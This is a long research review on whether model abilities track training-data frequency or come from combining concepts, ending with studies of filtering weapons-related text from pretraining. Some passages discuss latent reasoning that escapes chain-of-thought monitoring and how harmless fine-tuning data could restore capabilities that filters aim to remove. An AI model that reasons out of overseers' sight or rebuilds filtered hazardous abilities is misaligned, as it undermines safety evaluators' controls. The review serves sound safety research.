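A log-linear trend has no point at which an ability begins. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for such a point in Stable Diffusion by asking how many training pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, the model needs before it can imitate them recognisably. The ideal experiment would be to train many models on different numbers of pictures, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept.

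Instead, they took hundreds of people and artists who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies and generated 1,000 pictures for each. They scored how closely these resembled the real person or the artist's real work, sorted the scores by number of training pictures, and used a standard algorithm to find the threshold where the average score jumps. For models trained on 2.3 billion pictures with English captions, the threshold was 112 pictures for classical art styles, 198 for modern ones, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. A later model trained on a larger collection had higher thresholds, up to 527. All of these are tiny shares of the training data, since 364 pictures out of 2.3 billion is about one in six million.

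An algorithm that looks for a jump may find one even in scores that rise steadily, so the exact figures are uncertain. But when 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, the threshold correctly predicted in 82.5% of cases whether they saw a resemblance.

The method also assumes that every picture of a person is equally useful for training, and some of the results contradict this. One woman appeared in 706 training pictures but was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her badly. Verma and colleagues suspect that politicians have a lower threshold than celebrities because about twice as many of their pictures show one person. These thresholds are much higher than the ten or so samples that Okawa and colleagues' small models needed for a new colour.

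### Tasks that a model could work out

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, multiplied more accurately when the numbers were more common in its training text. Its accuracy was over 70 points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth, even though the least common ones still appeared millions of times. Even between 23 and 24, its accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Unlike with trivia, a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, so one that has learned to multiply should do equally well with both numbers.

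The study makes no causal claim, and small or round numbers are probably both more common and easier to multiply. The gap also depended heavily on the task and was smallest where the model had the simplest rule to learn. It was only about 16 points for addition, which the model got right around 90% of the time. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt included eight worked examples.

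*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tests separately how a model's accuracy varies with how common a task is and how probable its answer is. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, translated sentences into Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy for the most common variant and 23% for a rare one. It was also given messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It decoded 51% of them when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

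The cipher result is a problem for forecasts based only on how often an output appears in the training data. A sentence that never appeared there can still be highly probable because it resembles a great deal of ordinary text. A model may therefore produce a new but ordinary-looking output more easily than a forecaster would expect from a count of zero.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step before answering. Most of the differences between common and rare tasks vanished because the model was too good at the tasks for a difference to show. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. When the researchers made some of the tasks harder, such as by asking it to sort words that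 all start with the same letter, it again did better on the common version. It also used far more reasoning on the rare version of some tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. Its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% to 92% on ciphers.

So reasoning weakened the effect of task frequency but did not remove it. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, and testing whether frequency still affects them would require tasks they sometimes fail.

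### Answers and procedures

A plot of scores against counts does not show which documents a model relied on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which documents two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, relied on. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

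The factual results fit the frequency view fairly well. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero.

The documents that influenced answers to the math questions mostly showed how to do that kind of problem. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents that gave the formula, or computer code for it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different.

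The main weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data. Documents with the exact answers might have ranked highest if the sample had included them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sample did contain the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and the documents with those answers had little influence. A model is also unlikely to need a rare document to subtract four from seven. But the mathematics was very simple, so the study can't show whether models handle long or specialised problems in the same way.

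If the finding extends to harder tasks, it supports Michaud and colleagues' suggestion to count uses of a skill, because a model could learn each step of a harmful plan from harmless documents.

How much a model depends on frequency also varies by task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted training documents containing pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. They then measured how closely the probabilities Pythia models gave the answers followed these counts. The match was strongest for trivia, weaker for MMLU, a broad exam, and not statistically significant for translation. Larger models followed the counts more closely on trivia but not on the other tasks.

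In all but the smallest models, scores on every task rose with the amount of relevant text counted in the training data. A standard plot would have made trivia and translation look alike, though the models seem to have recalled answers for trivia and generalised for translation. More relevant text can help a model do either. The study provides less evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematical word problems.

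### Newer studies on open data

Since 2025, researchers have counted how often facts appear in the training data of newer open models, and frequency still predicts recall. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorted questions by the number of training documents that support the answer. Nanochat, a small open language model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents as on questions with five or fewer. *LUMOS* (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. In one set of results, accuracy was 70% to 76% on facts from the training data and about 33% on events that happened after the models' release. Recent events may differ from older facts in other ways, so frequency may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

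It is harder to say whether the trend has become less steep. The studies use different questions, corpora and ways of counting, so their slopes are hard to compare with the ten points per tenfold increase that Kandpal and colleagues found. Their results on open-book tests also conflict. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy generally rose with frequency even when the prompt supplied evidence, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy fell as frequency rose when they supplied the right paragraph. The clearest sign of weakening is still the comparison between GPT-4 and o1-preview, which concerns tasks that a model can work out by reasoning.

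*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examined how well a simple formula could recover relations, such as that between a country and its capital, from the internal activity of OLMo 3. The formula worked better for relations whose answers were common in the training data (a correlation of 0.57) and for those whose subject and answer often appeared together (0.46). The frequency of the subject alone made no clear difference. This partly agrees with the trivia results, though it measures how a model stores facts rather than how often it answers correctly.

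A model can also use frequency as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed a small OLMo 2 model through its first 1,000 training steps as it compared, for example, the areas of two countries. During those steps, the main predictor of its answers was how often each name appeared in the training data. Large countries probably get more mentions than small ones, so a model that picks the name it has seen more often will often be right without knowing either area. An evaluator could mistake these correct guesses for knowledge.

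### Errors in the counts

Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents that their program had marked as relevant. A third contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained related information, and 40% were not useful.

An error like this distorts the results less than it seems to. If 60% of the counted documents are relevant at every frequency, every true count is 0.6 times the measured one. On a logarithmic scale, that shifts the whole curve slightly sideways and leaves its slope unchanged. Errors are serious when they affect some items much more than others.

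People with more than one name are a common cause of undercounting. Verma and colleagues found 172 training pictures of the actress Thandiwe Newton, far below the threshold of 364, yet Stable Diffusion imitated her well. Many captions spelled her first name "Thandie", and including those raised the count to 12,349, about 72 times the original figure. Most of the other people whom the model imitated unexpectedly well also had a second name. Counts based on captions can also be too high, because only about 60% of the pictures whose captions named a person or style showed that person or style.

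A single total is also flawed, because a model may know a fact under one name but not another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts, changing only the name in the question. In a preliminary test, changing the name switched the largest Pythia model's answer between right and wrong in about 24% of cases. Small spelling differences had little effect, but aliases and abbreviations had more. Accuracy was related both to how often the particular name appeared and to how often the person or thing appeared under all its names. So knowledge learned under one name partly carries over to the others, and an evaluator who tests only one name may miss some of what the model knows.

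Translations and paraphrases are harder to find than names. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which a search for English phrases could easily miss. Researchers also have to decide how close together two mentions must be, because two names in one long document may be unrelated. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore looks for single sentences that are likely to express the fact, but this misses facts spread over several sentences. *LMEnt* (2025) also tries to identify what indirect mentions, such as pronouns, refer to. In a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, it identifies 400 million mentions of people and things, only 115 million of which are hyperlinks.

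The scores also have errors. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, describes how fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid obscure questions. Common methods of generating text also discard improbable words, which may include the correct answer to a question about something rare. A low score on rare content can therefore mean either that the model never learned the content or that it did but rarely produces it.

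Counts from one collection often predict counts in another. Kandpal and colleagues compared the number of relevant documents for each trivia question across five text collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between image collections. Someone without access to a model's training data could make a rough estimate from a public collection. The estimate would fail for any topic the developer had filtered out, and those are the topics a safety evaluator is most likely to care about.

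### What a count of zero means

A count of zero is the most important for comparing the two views, but the standard studies leave it out of their main results. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant documents because they thought the entity linker had probably made a mistake. Udandarao and colleagues excluded such concepts from their main plots for similar reasons but reported the results separately. The table gives the average accuracy of one CLIP design after training on three collections of different sizes.

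| Training pictures | Count of 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| 12 million | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| 400 million | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Udandarao and colleagues correctly stress that concepts with a count of zero do much worse than common ones, and that including them preserves the log-linear trend. But the model trained on 400 million pictures recognises zero-count concepts about half the time, as often as concepts with one to ten pictures. A larger model trained on the same collection recognises zero-count concepts 60% of the time. The trend is also flatter in the largest collection, where accuracy rises about six points per tenfold increase in frequency, compared with nine or ten in the smaller ones.

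The search may have missed pictures that were in the collection. The researchers set their image tagger to avoid false matches, accepting that it would overlook some real ones. If a search had an independent 50% chance of finding each matching picture, it would miss all of ten pictures only about once in a thousand times. Real misses are not independent, though, because the search will miss every picture of a species if the tagger cannot recognise it or the captions use another name for it. A larger collection could also contain more pictures that the search missed.

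Alternatively, the model may have inferred the concept from related ones. The red-necked grebe, a water bird, is among the concepts with a count of zero. A model that has learned to recognise other grebes, the colour red and necks could plausibly identify the bird, especially since a classification test only requires choosing from a list of names. The 52% is evidence for the composition view if this explanation is right, but is not evidence either way if the other one is.

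The counts alone are not enough to decide between these explanations. Deciding requires a test on unseen combinations of concepts, such as the one Wiedemer and colleagues ran on CLIP.

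## Tests on combinations missing from the training data

Long before language models, researchers argued about whether neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees it, since a network could learn either sentence without the other.

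In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can combine familiar words in new ways. They used SCAN, a small invented language of commands such as "walk twice", which a network has to translate into actions. Their networks learned "jump" on its own and saw other verbs with "twice" many times, but almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni got a network to pass tests of this kind by changing its training. They trained it on many small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so it couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to combine words. The 2018 failure was therefore at least partly due to how the networks were trained.

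In experiments with invented languages, researchers know exactly what a network was trained on, but Wiedemer and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the results carry over to real data. Their study uses photographs and web captions.

### Objects that never appeared together

Wiedemer and colleagues gave CLIP models a caption and had them find the matching picture in a test collection, or the reverse. A model succeeded if the right item was among its ten best guesses. The researchers searched each model's training data for 945 kinds of object named in the test captions, then picked out the test items that combined familiar objects that never appeared together in that data. Since the test items are real photographs, the combinations are at least plausible.

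Between 17% and 44% of the captions described a combination missing from the training data. CLIP found the right picture about as often for these captions as for those with familiar combinations, but it did slightly worse on new combinations when finding the caption for a picture. The pattern held for several model designs and for training sets of 3 million to 400 million pictures.

The strong form of the frequency view predicts failure on all the new combinations, so this is clear evidence against it. But frequency still predicted success when the researchers counted the objects separately and took the geometric mean:

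f_avg(x) = (f(o₁) · f(o₂) · … · f(oₙ))^(1/n),

where f(o₁) to f(oₙ) are the training frequencies of the n objects in item x. CLIP's success rate rose with this average in a roughly straight line, flattening only when the best models approached 100%.

Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are the bottleneck, but their formula does not quite match this conclusion because it lets a common object make up for a rare one. If one object appeared 1,000,000 times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Two objects that appeared 10,000 times each have the same mean, so both pairs have the same predicted chance of success. If the rare object set the limit, the first pair would have a lower chance.

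The table compares three possible rules. It uses the same invented log-linear trend as before, which rises 20 percentage points per tenfold increase, up to 100%.

| Rule | 1,000,000 and 100 | 10,000 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the frequencies | 80% | 80% |
| Product of the separate success rates | 40% | 64% |
| Success rate of the rarer object alone | 40% | 80% |

Only the last rule describes a true bottleneck. The researchers did not test the geometric mean against the other two. They could do so by comparing items that have the same mean but differ in how evenly their objects are spread.

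Adding data still helps most for rare objects. Going from 100 pictures of an object to 1,000 multiplies the mean by about 3.2, while the same gain from the common object would take 9 million more pictures. This supports the researchers' advice to balance the objects in a training set, but it doesn't show that making one component of a harmful picture rare would keep a model from combining it with common ones.

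The test is also easier than drawing a picture. If only a few photographs in the collection contain a snowboard, a model could find the one with a teapot and a snowboard by recognising the snowboard alone. The test covers only objects, not actions or styles. Some of the "new" combinations probably did appear in training, because the search missed objects that the captions left out. For items with more than two objects, some of the pairs may have appeared together in training.

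### Unusual pairs

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that co-occurrence does affect CLIP. Rare pairs often consist of rare words, so they used a measure that separates the two, called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ),

where p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each word and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. If "teapot" and "snowboard" each appear in one caption in a thousand, they should meet by chance in one caption in a million. PMI is positive if they meet more often than that and negative if they meet less often.

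The researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each containing an object for CLIP to identify and a second object. Accuracy fell from roughly 47% for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI to roughly 33% for the 5% with the lowest, a drop of 14 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest model (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points). Pasting a small picture of an unlikely object into an ordinary photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points.

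CLIP was less accurate at recognising familiar objects in unlikely pairs, but it kept about 70% of its accuracy even on the least likely ones. This fits a forecast of failure less well than a forecast that models can combine familiar concepts, with some loss of accuracy when the combination is unusual. Qu and Xie also observed informally that Flux, which generated the test pictures, produced realistic images even of unlikely pairs. But its developer has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check which pairs it had seen.

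### Joining two facts

A language model may know who performed the song *Imagine* and who John Lennon married, but still fail to name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model must first identify the performer and then the spouse. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2023 for the share of two-hop questions on which a model knows both facts but fails to combine them, and that they found a significant gap in several models.

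Most of these failures occur when the model has to answer immediately. If it can first write "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", it only has to look up one fact at a time.

A right answer is also hard to interpret because many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so the model may have learned that link directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

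Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The facts formed 693 chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a question that combined the facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, along with its answer, to show the models how to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

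The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on the 243 test chains. Accuracy on both parts was near 100%, so the product formula would have forecast near-perfect success.

The order in which a model stores facts does not seem to explain the low accuracy. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, so it can use one fact to look up another only if the second is stored in a later layer. If facts were stored at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, yet accuracy was far below 50%. Forcing the right order during training did not help either. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents "Hay" differently when it is an answer than when it is the start of a question, so the model can't use the result of the first lookup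 in the second.

The models did much better when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, Llama 3 learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, so it should have recalled both about 64% of the time. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. The models could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

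Co-occurrence therefore matters a great deal when a model has to combine facts without writing out its reasoning. This limitation gives little protection in practice, because nearly all users can let a model do so. It is more useful to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, since a model that has to write down its steps is easier to monitor.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

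A developer could delete every document that states a hazardous fact but leave many that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints. The study fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about places with names like "City 50337", each giving the distance or direction to a known city. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one, but distances to a few known cities together determine its position.

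None of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown city, and the researchers added error to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. The training data included about 5,000 statements for each of five unknown cities. After training, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and typical food, without writing out its reasoning. It consistently beat a baseline that used the same answers with the city names shuffled.

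Models also learned how biased a coin was from the results of single flips, and worked out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. When GPT-3.5 received up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them, and had to answer immediately, it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a finding similar to those in *Connecting the Dots*, in which models could put into words a behaviour that their training had only shown them by example.

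This result means that a count of zero for the explicit statement doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the fact. But the experiment was easier than reconstructing a deleted fact. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to infer that an unfamiliar label referred to it. It also had thousands of clean hints in the same format, whereas hints on the web would be fewer and mixed with unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues call this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures, and leave open how much it matters for current models.

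### Combining several skills in one text

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that larger models can combine more skills at once, including in combinations missing from their training data. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this prediction. It uses 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to show all k skills in a few sentences on the topic. Another model grades the result, and people check a sample of the grades.

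Most models already struggled to combine three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. People found the task hard too. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to write a text that combined four skills.

The random choice supports an argument that some of the texts must be new. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101. Each topic was a word that appears about once in every million words of ordinary text, so a training set of ten trillion words would mention it about ten million times. Even if every mention came in a passage with a different set of five skills, the passages would cover only about 13% of the sets. A model that succeeds on more than 13% of the sets must therefore have produced some combinations absent from its training data.

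This is a simplified version of the argument, and it isn't airtight. For example, a passage that shows seven of the skills covers 21 different sets of five, though most passages probably show far fewer than five skills. Yu and colleagues themselves estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill texts combined skills and topic in a way its training data never had. For six-skill texts, they estimated more than half. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time.

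The frequency of the individual skills still mattered. When the researchers dropped 17 skills that were common in web text, the test became much harder for most models.

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) then tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. They had GPT-4 write about 14,000 short texts with one, two or three skills and fine-tuned two open models on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The main test combined other kinds of skills, such as logic and common-sense physics, which the models had practised only one at a time. The table shows how often Llama 2 13B got full marks on this test.

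| Fine-tuned on texts with | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills almost doubled the success rate for one skill but hardly changed it for combinations of three. Training on combinations of other skills raised the three-skill rate to 37%. A model therefore seems able to learn how to combine skills separately from the skills themselves, and practice combining some skills helps it combine others. The gains were much smaller for combinations of four and five skills, sizes the models had never practised.

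From the model's 96% success rate on single skills, the product formula predicts 88% for three skills combined and 82% for five, but the actual rates were 37% and 2%. Fitting five skills into four sentences is harder than showing each one separately, and the formula doesn't account for this. A forecaster who tested only single skills would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to combine them.

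The result is less reassuring for models with open weights, because someone could improve a model's ability to combine skills by fine-tuning it on a few thousand harmless texts, and a filter for harmful content would catch none of them.

### Failures that grow with depth

Long calculations are a different challenge because each step depends on the ones before. Dziri and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) tested language models on problems such as multiplying whole numbers and found that performance got much worse as the problems grew.

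Falling accuracy on longer problems doesn't by itself show that a model cannot combine what it knows, because more steps mean more chances for error even if the model combines them perfectly. If such a model gets 99% of single-digit products right, it will succeed 85% of the time at multiplying two four-digit numbers, which takes 16 products, but only 53% of the time with two eight-digit numbers, which takes 64.

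For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 generators of mathematical problems, each with adjustable difficulty, and tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The accuracy of all four fell from near 100% towards zero as the problems became more complex. On one family of counting problems, dozens of attempts at the hardest level produced no correct answer.

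Errors in single steps explain only part of this. When DeepSeek-R1 failed to find the rank of a matrix, a task with a standard step-by-step method, its individual calculations were more accurate on harder problems. But it did fewer of them and guessed more. Calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning at the easiest level to less than 40% at the hardest. Models also changed correct answers to wrong ones, which happened in about 38% of the wrong responses at the easiest level.

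The second half of the study is closer to the question of new combinations. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which lets a model try problems and rewards it for correct answers. They then tested three kinds of generalization:

- Exploratory generalization means solving harder problems of a familiar type. Training on easy logic puzzles raised accuracy on harder ones by 53 percentage points, but the gain in geometry was only 8.
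- Compositional generalization means solving a problem that merges two skills the model practised separately. After training, the model often did well on each skill, but its accuracy on the merged problems usually rose by 6 points or less. It learned to find greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials, yet got no better at problems that needed both.
- Transformative generalization means dropping a familiar method for a new one. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one type of problem where the model had started at 70%, training made it 30 points worse.

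These merged problems are harder than problems that take a chain of steps, because the researchers excluded any that a model could solve by using one skill and then the other. Their result is a reason not to assume that a model with two skills can always merge them. However, they used a small model and about 1,000 training problems per experiment, and none of the training problems required merging skills.

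### Learning to combine by trial and error

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that this lack of practice was the problem. They taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". For example, one removes the vowels and another adds a reversed copy. Applied in that order, they turn "teapot" into "tpt" and then "tpttpt". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model on some of the functions, and tested the copies on combinations of the others.

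One copy of the model was trained only on single functions and got about 90% of them right. The product formula would therefore forecast 81% for two functions and 73% for three, but this copy scored below 25% on two and almost zero on three. Another copy was trained on pairs of functions and scored 64% on new pairs. It scored about 30% on sets of three and 15% on sets of four, though its training included neither.

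The type of training also mattered. A model that instead learned to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on sets of three. Yuan and colleagues also found that before the model practised pairs, more than half of its mistakes on sets of three came from ignoring the combination, often by applying just one of the functions. Afterwards, it no longer made this mistake, and most of its remaining errors were in single functions.

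The ability to combine functions carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a model must reach a target number using a given set of numbers. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number problems. This rose to 35% after practice that included combining string functions, but only to about 20% after practice with string functions that did not include combinations. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. A model needed both the basic skills and the ability to combine them, but it could learn the two from different data.

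This is probably the most worrying result here for data filtering. If a model can learn to combine concepts by training on strings of letters, removing harmful combinations from its training data does not affect that ability. The tasks are artificial, though, and the researchers say real reasoning rarely divides into such clear parts.

Later work supports the finding on more natural problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on prompts that each combined two mathematical problems, then tested them on prompts that combined three. The smallest model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems instead, and the largest reached 78%, compared with 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could use calculations with structures they had never practised. Difficulty depended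 on how the parts fit together, and the models learned calculations with evenly balanced parts earlier than long, lopsided ones.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had first been given worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* describes this finding as in tension with Yuan's result.

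Ma and Anand (2026) go further in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, and argue that a model's ability to combine steps comes nearly entirely from the examples it is fine-tuned on. Their models wrote short programs that transform coloured grids. Some two-step programs have a one-step equivalent. For example, flipping a grid both vertically and horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn this example without learning to combine steps. Models fine-tuned on programs that needed two steps solved about 18% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts, compared with less than 1% for models fine-tuned on programs that could be reduced to one. With 250 examples that needed two steps, the success rate reached 34%. Reinforcement learning then added about two percentage points and did not help with longer programs.

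*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite result in an artificial system where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

How often the models could solve their practice problems before training may explain much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. Yuan's model practised pairs, which it could already solve occasionally. The model in *Select and Improve* practised problems with three to five parts, and Ma and Anand's models could not solve any two-step tasks before fine-tuning. If this is right, a forecaster should look for a small but real success rate on simple combinations, because further training could turn it into success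 on longer ones. A score of zero on a long combination would be much weaker evidence of what the model could learn.

### Which failures have disappeared

A different kind of training eliminated the SCAN failure, and leading models now fail much less often on two-hop questions without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model is unlikely to have seen the answer next to such a question because the links are so arbitrary. GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-hop questions right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, got 60%. On three-hop questions, GPT-4 got 4% and Gemini 3 Pro got 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

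Part of Gemini's score came from adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt. This raised its accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%, presumably because the extra text let it do more computation. Gemini's normal reasoning was also difficult to switch off, and Greenblatt thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it, which would make its scores too high.

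The progress has overturned at least one forecast. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. As a test, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. In a harder version, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did.

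The sharp declines in accuracy reported in *OMEGA* are for models from early 2025. Today's models can prove new theorems, so they can probably handle much more complex problems before their accuracy drops sharply, but a direct comparison would require rerunning the tests. The same applies to the multiplication problems of 2023 and to Skill-Mix.

Smaller models still show the two-hop failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of different designs from scratch and found that only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, began to join two facts without written steps. Even these reached only about 50% on simple questions about birth years, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. A forecaster studying models of this size would have seen almost no sign of Gemini's performance.

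## Filtering hazardous text and biological sequences

Filtering experiments can test the two views. Researchers train one model on a full data set and another on the same data with the hazardous content removed. The second model should lack the hazardous ability if ability depends on how often that content appeared, but it should be able to rebuild some of the ability from the remaining data if ability depends on how well the model can combine concepts. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with trivia, and more recent studies have used proxies for hazardous knowledge.

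If a model fails to rebuild a filtered capability, that is weaker evidence against the composition view than it seems, because a filter that deletes every document on a topic also deletes many of the component concepts. Once those are rare, failure is expected under both views. A narrow filter is a better test because it leaves more of those concepts in the data, and perhaps also hints that a model can piece together, as in *Connecting the Dots*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practical settings from benign data that passes a filter.

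### What a multiple-choice score measures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a filter meant to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to score every document for harmfulness. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples.

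Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP, a public set of four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. It did not significantly lower scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

The other two-thirds of the margin could come from documents the filter missed, recombined knowledge or good guessing, and the experiment can't separate these. The unfiltered model also scored so low that there was little room for a large drop. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to measure how much of the lost ability prompting or further training would restore.

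They also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. They first compared classifiers on documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the filter became useless, and the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

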